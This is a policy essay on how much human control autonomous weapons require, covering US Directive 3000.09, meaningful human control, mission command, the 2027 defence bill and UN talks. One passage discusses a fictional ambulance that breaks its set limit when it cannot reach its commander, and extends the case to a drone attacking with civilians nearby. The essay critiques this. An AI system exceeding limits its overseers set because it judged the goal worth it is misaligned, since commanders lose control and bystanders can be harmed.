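The warship's crew may use the automatic mode. Suppose the ship then sails into a strait under an airline route, and the captain wants it to defend itself against aircraft too. The exception covers only defences against shells and missiles, so a person should choose which aircraft to attack, if any, while the missile defence stays automatic. Aegis captains can already mix settings this way.

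However, the arrangement works only if the computer can tell an aircraft from a missile, and Patriot's computer failed to do so with the British Tornado. The ask-first design is a simpler rule of the same kind and has the same weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that defensive systems could colour objects on the screen by how closely they resemble known projectiles. That might help if the officer has time to look at the screen.

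Over the town, the operator needs live pictures, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone may attack only targets the operator has already chosen. This gives up much of the military advantage of a drone that finds its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that loss because a street can change a lot in two hours. For the same reason, they reject a Dutch proposal that commanders' control during the planning of an attack is enough. They also see a benefit in tying the pace of attacks to human reaction times, since wars between fast machines could escalate before anyone understood what was happening.

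The rules are less clear if planners have already mapped one radar on a hill outside the town and send the drone to destroy it. Under the exception for known targets, a program could select the radar, with a person approving the attack, but the drone's loitering is a reason to require more human control. A treaty would have to specify which consideration takes priority.

The Minab school strike shows a more serious problem with that exception. The operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed since planning, but the building at Minab had become a school years earlier. A final check would have to establish that the target is still military, even if it looks the same as it did during planning.

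### Who supports whom

Some earlier American planning divided the work differently. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (Junker, 2011), a set of slides by a US Navy research official who led a Pentagon council on autonomy, distinguished between machines that support a person and people who support a machine. Where the machine supports the person, the goal was a system that understands what the person intends and needs human control only to define the mission. Where people support the machine, as analysts do when they watch hours of drone video, the goal was to need as few people as possible, ideally none.

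Both goals reduce the human's role whatever the mission, so this is not partnership in Amoroso and Tamburrini's sense. The distinction is still useful for examining how people work in practice. Lavender was meant to support the Israeli officers who approved its targets, but an officer who only glances at each name is closer to supporting the machine. A planner with Junker's second goal would try to do without that officer, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would have the officer make an informed choice among targets.

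In the US roadmap for 2017–2042, collaboration meant that the operator decided whether to engage and the machines did most of the rest. That division is simple, but it is the same for a patrol in a crowded street as for a submarine hunt.

### Mission command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) models the human-machine relationship on how officers command one another. Under *mission command*, which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander states an operation's purpose, desired result and limits, and lets subordinates choose the method. For example, a lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge until dark can move the machine guns without asking. NATO has adopted mission command as its general philosophy of command.

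The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper, Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023). Devitt proposed that commanders write directives before they deploy an autonomous weapon, modelled on the advance directives in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues extend the phrase to machines that carry out a commander's intent. They argue that human control in the usual sense depends on a radio link that enemies can jam, and that it slows down a force trying to decide faster than its opponent.

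The conflict is smaller than they suggest. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but Amoroso and Tamburrini also count a missile as under human control when a person chose its target, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.

Their worked example is a fictional driverless ambulance, not a weapon. The commander tells it to take a badly wounded soldier to a field hospital and picks a partly hidden route from the three it offers. The vehicle must put concealment before speed and report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows it by 2–3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour. The commander later approves this.

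Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment of whether the principles of mission command can apply to machines. The earlier assessment was mixed on shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and agree that mutual trust is impossible. They also cite recent progress in AI, but the vehicle behaved well because they wrote the story that way. The story illustrates the method but doesn't show that a machine could follow it in battle.

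Madison and colleagues describe two briefings that armies use to check that people have understood their orders. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain how they plan to carry out the mission. Madison and colleagues attribute a friendly-fire attack on US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 partly to reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings. The fictional ambulance also repeats its orders back. But a drone could repeat "attack only army lorries" perfectly and still mistake a school bus for one, so its commander would also need to see how it classifies vehicles.

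### Who sets the rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions by treaty, for particular types of weapon and use. Governments might have to tell one another which exceptions they rely on and why, keep a record of each engagement, and hand it over on request if there were good evidence of illegal autonomous attacks. This would let people set the limits calmly, before a war. But some major powers, including the United States, have opposed such a treaty. Without an agreement, the rules taken literally would not let even Phalanx fire automatically.

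Under mission command, the commander can set limits minutes before the machine sets off. These limits can fit the situation much better, but the commander, who most needs the mission to succeed, also decides how much control to keep. Hepworth and colleagues would restrict that choice by testing and certifying machines beforehand for particular missions.

Ekelhof argues that rules about weapons miss much of the control that people exercise. By one Pentagon intelligence specialist's estimate, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software that helps them build target lists can determine whom a force attacks, even though it isn't a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with Estonia and Finland that the final interaction between a person and a weapon matters most. The Minab strike suggests that both the earlier intelligence work and the final interaction need rules, because the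 wrong entry was already in the database by the time anyone approved the strike.

### When conditions change during an attack

The facts in the "if" part can stop being true after launch. A fishing boat may enter an empty stretch of sea, or a truck that a drone is following may turn into a market. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes one remedy, in which the weapon should, in certain cases, either get further input from its operator before continuing or end the attack. This works well for a drone that can fly away, but is much less attractive for a ship's gun with a missile approaching.

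The fictional ambulance did the opposite. It asked for input, got none and went beyond its limit because the commander wanted to save the soldier. A sensible human driver would have done the same. But a commander might also send a drone to destroy a rocket launcher before it fires, with orders to ask first if anyone is within 200 metres. If a family walked past while the link was down, a drone that followed the same approach would attack because its purpose was to stop the rockets. If that attack was unlawful, approving it afterwards would not make it lawful.

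Hepworth and colleagues call the ambulance's behaviour a "failsafe-mode action", but a drone that was fail-safe in Scharre's sense would have done only what a person had authorized. They do say that machines must stay within certified bounds, and that designers should build in the ethical and legal constraints that also bind the commander. For a weapon, this would have to mean keeping to some limits, such as the one on people nearby, even when breaking them would serve the mission's purpose.

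### Whether "partner" hides who is responsible

Unlike a human partner, a machine cannot share the blame for a failure or be court-martialed. Kuptel and Williams insist that commanders remain responsible for both the people and the machines under their command. They think existing criminal law is probably adequate, because people will still program these weapons, send them out and approve their use.

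Amoroso and Tamburrini are less confident. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, and everyone involved might be able to say they played only a small part and couldn't have predicted what the machine would do. Their high default reduces this risk by ensuring that a person chose the target. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always precedes a weapon's use, and they rely on the unit's existing rules and command structure to ensure accountability. But the embassy bombing in Belgrade showed that tracing those decisions doesn't always identify a culprit.

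The word "command" can also mislead. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, warns that people are using "commander" and "command responsibility" in ways that depart from international criminal law. Under that law, command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A drone can't commit a crime, so calling it a subordinate doesn't settle whether the doctrine covers what it does.

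Hepworth and colleagues recognize a related danger, that soldiers might start to treat a supply vehicle like a loyal dog because a software quirk keeps it following the platoon sergeant. Yet they also propose giving robots something like a rank, to show what each is fit to do and where it belongs in the flow of information. Orders could reduce the confusion by naming the officer who set a drone's limits and the officer who can call it off.

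### Using the rules under pressure

A crew under attack can't work through a long questionnaire. Suppose the rules depend on only seven facts. Six have two possible answers, and the seventh, whether civilians are present, can be yes, no or unknown. That already gives 192 combinations. The default makes this manageable, because a force has to list only the few exceptions and can treat everything else alike. Staff can also settle most of the facts in advance, such as whether a weapon can loiter, because they won't change during a battle. The captain then has to judge only what can change, mainly what the target is and who is nearby.

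When those facts are uncertain, the default is for a person to choose the target. In a town, this usually just delays an attack, but at sea the delay may let a missile hit the ship, so a captain will be tempted to assume that the conditions for the automatic mode hold.

The rules also can't ensure that the person chooses well. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were facing an Iranian fighter with a pilot aboard. The rules would have required a person to make that decision, as happened. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore add obligations on training and design. Operators would learn where a weapon tends to fail, and the weapon would have to present its data in a form they can understand and explain what it proposes. In 2019 they acknowledged that deep neural networks, the usual basis of image recognition, mostly couldn't do this, and they concluded that weapons that don't meet these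 requirements are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken strictly, that would exclude even a very accurate recognition system if it couldn't explain its choices.

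## Human judgment and meaningful control as policy standards

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would fix the human role in advance for each type of weapon and use. Governments and campaigners use much looser standards. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain wants "context-appropriate human involvement", and campaigners at the UN ask for "meaningful human control". An engineer couldn't tell from any of these phrases whether to build a weapon that waits for approval or one that fires unless somebody stops it.

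### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense set its standard in 2012 and kept it in its revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In its 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called the word flexible and argued that no single level suits every situation. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. Even though nobody sees the radar before a radar-hunting munition explodes, a commander who knows what the munition attacks might meet this standard when sending it over empty desert, but might not when sending it over a city.

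The directive categorizes weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. The table applies the 2023 rules to some examples.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot chooses each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that locks on after launch, if the crew times the shot so that it should find only the chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
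| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat from drones | Autonomous, but exempt since 2023 | No |
| Munition that searches for radars with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that selects people as targets | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sea mine, or software for cyberattacks | Outside the directive | No |

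A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode also needs the review, unless its autonomous use is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

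Reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. Before it enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change in its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review, so approval to hunt radars in a desert would not cover hunting lorries in a town. The deputy defense secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

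Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision of the directive, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It permits approval, veto and fully unsupervised designs, but requires more paperwork for some of them. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn pointed out in Breaking Defense that the newest exemption makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog if it defends uncrewed vehicles and targets only equipment.

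It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. But DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't learn from past decisions what "appropriate" means.

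### Why "a human is always in the loop" was never US policy

The directive doesn't mention a loop. The idea that it requires a human in the loop probably comes from officials, who have used the phrase for years. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, collects examples in his law journal article *The End of the Loop* (2026). In 2021 a colonel who worked on defences against small drones told reporters, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop".

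The colonel may well have been right about those defences. A commander's rules of engagement can be stricter than the directive, and can require approval for every shot in one operation but not in the next. But other officials were already moving away from requiring approval. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told senators he wanted to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, so that forces could act "at the speed of relevance". By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

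The directive gives arms makers an incentive to keep a person choosing targets, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. But a military in a hurry can ignore that incentive by going through the review or asking for a waiver.

### The directive's status in December 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for a review every year after that. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to American policy.

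The Pentagon's leaders appear to want a looser standard. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. Yet in June Senator Ruben Gallego still described the directive as the core policy on these weapons, and the order required the Pentagon to update the directive, not scrap it.

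Gallego worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked whether the Pentagon had studied how weaker safeguards might endanger its own troops. He also raised a danger that critics of autonomous weapons rarely mention, which is that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the country would close its bases to them.

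### Meaningful human control

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it criticized British policy for not explaining what human control over weapons involved. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper. They started from two claims that they expected most people to accept: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

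From these they derived four requirements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the result they want, how the technology works and the place where they will use it.
- A person judges and acts in time, and somebody can intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable for what happens.

This standard is stricter than having a human in the loop, because it rules out some attacks that a person has approved. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine would fail it, as would the strike on the school in Minab if the planners were working from an outdated record. The standard can also be more lenient, because a commander who sends a well-tested weapon into a small, empty area for ten minutes may have more meaningful control than an officer who approves names all day.

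Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about whether a person should control the weapon itself, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), or each attack. The choice affects which weapons already in use meet the standard.

| Weapon | Can a person control it after launch or activation? | Did a person choose the target? | Did a person judge this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
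| Homing missile locked on to one tank, with no recall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, by ordering it to hold fire | No | Only in advance, by deciding when to turn it on |
| Munition that searches for radars for two hours | No | No | Only if the launch counts as judging every possible attack |

A treaty that required human control over the weapon would ban an ordinary missile and allow Phalanx. A treaty that required a person to carry out the critical functions, the Red Cross's focus, would do the reverse. The advocacy group Article 36 called for control over individual attacks, a standard that fits the missile well but leaves Phalanx open to argument.

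The dispute is then about what counts as one attack. The law of war defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, without limiting their size or duration. Suppose a commander sends 50 munitions over 400 square kilometres for six hours to destroy a brigade's vehicles. If this is a single attack, one decision covers a lorry that parks beside a clinic hours later, whereas if it is 50 attacks, the commander has judged almost none of them. Article 36 wanted limits on the time and area that one decision can cover, because without them a force could meet the standard just by calling a whole battle an attack.

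### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy has moved towards the American one. The 2018 British definition of an autonomous weapon covered only machines that did not exist. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by controlling it through limits set beforehand.

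Britain therefore permits an unsupervised weapon if its limits are tight enough for the place and the task. It rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate" human involvement, but leaves the ministry to decide what is appropriate. "Involvement" is weaker than "judgment" or "control", since a sailor who turns a key is involved. The policy requires more than that only if the ministry reads "context-appropriate" that way. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

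### The case against the loop

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. The first of his four objections is that people can define the loop however they like. His example is the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones, which a pilot would direct much as a coach calls plays. The pilot seems to be in the loop when giving the order, but the drone might then break off to attack something that threatens the pilot's aircraft. Whether the pilot is still in the loop at that point depends on whether the loop means the whole mission or the individual shot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who gives only the first order as out of the loop.

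His second objection is that the phrase sets no minimum for how good the person's involvement has to be. The third is that it draws attention away from what people do earlier and encourages policymakers to "slap a human in" near the end. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows the harm this can do, since the fatal mistake came weeks before the flight. The fourth is that a loop suits an isolated decision but not a system in which many people and programs affect one another.

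DiNapoli would replace the loop as the policy standard with meaningful human control over developing, selecting and engaging targets, using different methods at different stages. This would permit any of the usual designs if people had enough control earlier on, but would exclude perfunctory human approval at the end. He thinks the Pentagon already applies such a standard, though its parts are scattered, but this is hard to confirm while the reviews remain secret. His view also fits poorly with the US position at the UN, which has favored the word "judgment" over "control".

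His objections show that "a human is in the loop" is a poor standard, but not that the loop terms are useless. Someone who knows that a ship's gun is in an on-the-loop mode knows what it will do if the officer does nothing. They couldn't learn that from the phrase "meaningful human control." The F/A-18 pilot died in 2003 partly because an officer lost track of what the weapon would do if no one intervened.

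Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, allows the loop terms this limited use. They may help to describe a weapon, he writes, but they confuse decisions about when to use it. Like the Australian article that proposed "human starts the loop", he counts people as always in control of autonomous weapons because of what they decide before launch. He wants the Pentagon to define good judgment across the whole engagement, and to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. His framework has four parts:

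- *Certification.* The people who plan for and launch these weapons would need special training, recorded as a formal skill. One organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation school, would be in charge of it.
- *Authority.* If a trained staff has planned a lawful attack, the commander's decision to launch satisfies the standard of appropriate judgment. Deveraux warns against reserving that decision for very senior officers.
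- *Restrictions.* The Pentagon might limit the types of target and situation in general. Most limits would come from a checklist that a unit completes for each mission.
- *Accountability.* Units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and a shared database would spread the lessons, as one does for aviation accidents.

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy rocket launchers hidden in a valley. Its certified staff checks which villages are occupied, confines the munitions to the valley's northern half, sets them to shut down after 40 minutes and records who approved the plan. The munitions then search and attack without any human supervision. Deveraux's framework permits this, but not the same launch by untrained staff with no checklist. He treats missile defence separately, as teamwork between people and machines.

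The directive describes at length how to develop and approve a weapon, but has much less on how to use it. It requires operators to be trained and commanders to stay within what the reviewers approved, but these rules don't help a brigade decide how close to a village it can use the weapon.

His starting point is less useful, because people also design, assign and launch the weapons that go wrong. If humans are always in control, careful and reckless attacks both count as controlled, and only the four parts of the framework can tell them apart. The second part is the weakest, because a staff can follow every step of a planning process and still rely on a bad database, as the reviewers of the Belgrade target did. Completing the process should therefore count as evidence of judgment, but not as proof.

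### What the definitions should cover

In Just Security, Noah Tan calls for less than either officer does, arguing that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. The brigade whose drones arrive 20 minutes after a tank formation has scattered illustrates the gap in those definitions. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", but doesn't specify how far the group may spread out, or how old the selection may be, before the drones are effectively choosing the targets.

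A short clarification could settle such cases. If a selection lapsed once the tanks left the area where the operator saw them, the drones would have to get a new decision or count as autonomous. This would move the swarm into the category that needs senior review, without banning it.

A larger dispute concerns software like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, want to keep it separate from autonomous weapons. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they divide military operations into three stages: the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets, and the use of particular weapons. Maven belongs to the second stage, so they don't consider it a weapon. They also argue that autonomy is a matter of how much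 discretion a weapon has, so it's more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

By contrast, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Horowitz and Kahn's categories are tidier and avoid sending every planning tool through a review designed for missiles. But the directive expressly excludes systems that aren't weapons, so under their approach some other rule has to cover the stage at which the Minab strike reportedly went wrong. DiNapoli's proposal would cover that stage without classifying Maven as a weapon.

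### The US defence bill for 2027

Congress may turn part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds details that the directive lacks. Autonomous systems would have to:

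- let human operators supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Approval and veto designs could meet these conditions, but Harpy probably could not, because nobody can supervise or recall it after launch. A drone that normally has a radio link but loses it to jamming is harder to classify. Engineers could argue that a shutdown timer is a way to end an attack, while a critic could answer that nobody is supervising the drone. Lawyers would have to decide whether a weapon must allow supervision in principle or throughout its flight, and that choice would determine how much of the bill still has effect when an enemy jams the link.

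In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and create a database of failures and near misses, much like the one Deveraux wants. It would require the Pentagon's testing office to make sure the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Horowitz and Kahn make the opposite criticism, that the bill contains dozens of pages of rules about small details.

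The draft bans AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no exceptions. A 2024 White House framework already required a "human in the loop" for the president's nuclear decisions, and it is one of the few American policies to use that phrase. But the June 2026 order cancelled the memorandum behind that framework, along with "associated guidance", and has no nuclear rule of its own.

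A House subcommittee proposed language on AI that influences the use of force at earlier stages, through planning, developing targets or recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That language would cover Maven whether or not it is considered a weapon. None of these provisions binds the Pentagon until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it, and lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of it in early December, The Washington Sun reported.

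### The presidential order and the new command

The June order already binds the Pentagon, but the control it requires has little to do with individual attacks. AI systems must be "controllable", which the order defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who grounds a fleet of drones after the first wrong attack meets that definition. The order therefore permits all three designs, including weapons with no human on the loop, and leaves any stricter limit to the new version of the directive.

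Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to be operating. A new command of this type needs legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

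Creating a headquarters neither permits nor excludes any design, but it could affect how people use the designs. Under the memo, the armed services must set up career fields for robotics, and whoever trains those specialists will shape what they do when a drone's classification looks wrong. The command would be an obvious place for Deveraux's certification. It will also have strong reasons to field weapons quickly, because its mission is to build cheap unmanned forces fast.

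### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to set a limit by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently.

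Horowitz and Kahn think the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out partly because they defined autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon's definition includes supervised guns like Phalanx. Anthropic's term, as Human Rights Watch describes it, covers only weapons that operate without a person, so its limit would prohibit out-of-the-loop designs but allow those in which a person must approve an attack, and probably those in which a person can veto one. Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that large language models would currently add much to such weapons, because drones need small programs with narrow tasks. If they are right, Anthropic's refusal ruled out a use of Claude that was unlikely to happen soon. It did not stop the military from using Claude alongside Maven in the war on Iran.

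A supplier's refusal binds only that supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. The June order doesn't name the company, but it requires agencies to ensure that no commercial firm can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, with waivers of up to a year. Few suppliers will now find it easy to impose a limit like Anthropic's.

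### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2017. Horowitz and Kahn note that the group only recently agreed on how to characterize these weapons and has not yet defined them.

Drafts of the group's text call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Under the drafts, states would limit things such as the types of target and the duration and area of an attack. A rule like this would permit Phalanx, and also an unsupervised munition within tight limits, but would exclude a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate or control. It would not require a person to approve each attack,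 so an armed force that already accepts the American standard might have to change little beyond its documentation.

The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision to negotiate a protocol. The conference also could not bind any armed force by itself, because a protocol applies only to states that later accept it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

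Supporters of a treaty could also go through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations that no single country can block. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on the subject. Governments tired of waiting for consensus also wrote the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries building autonomous weapons, did not.
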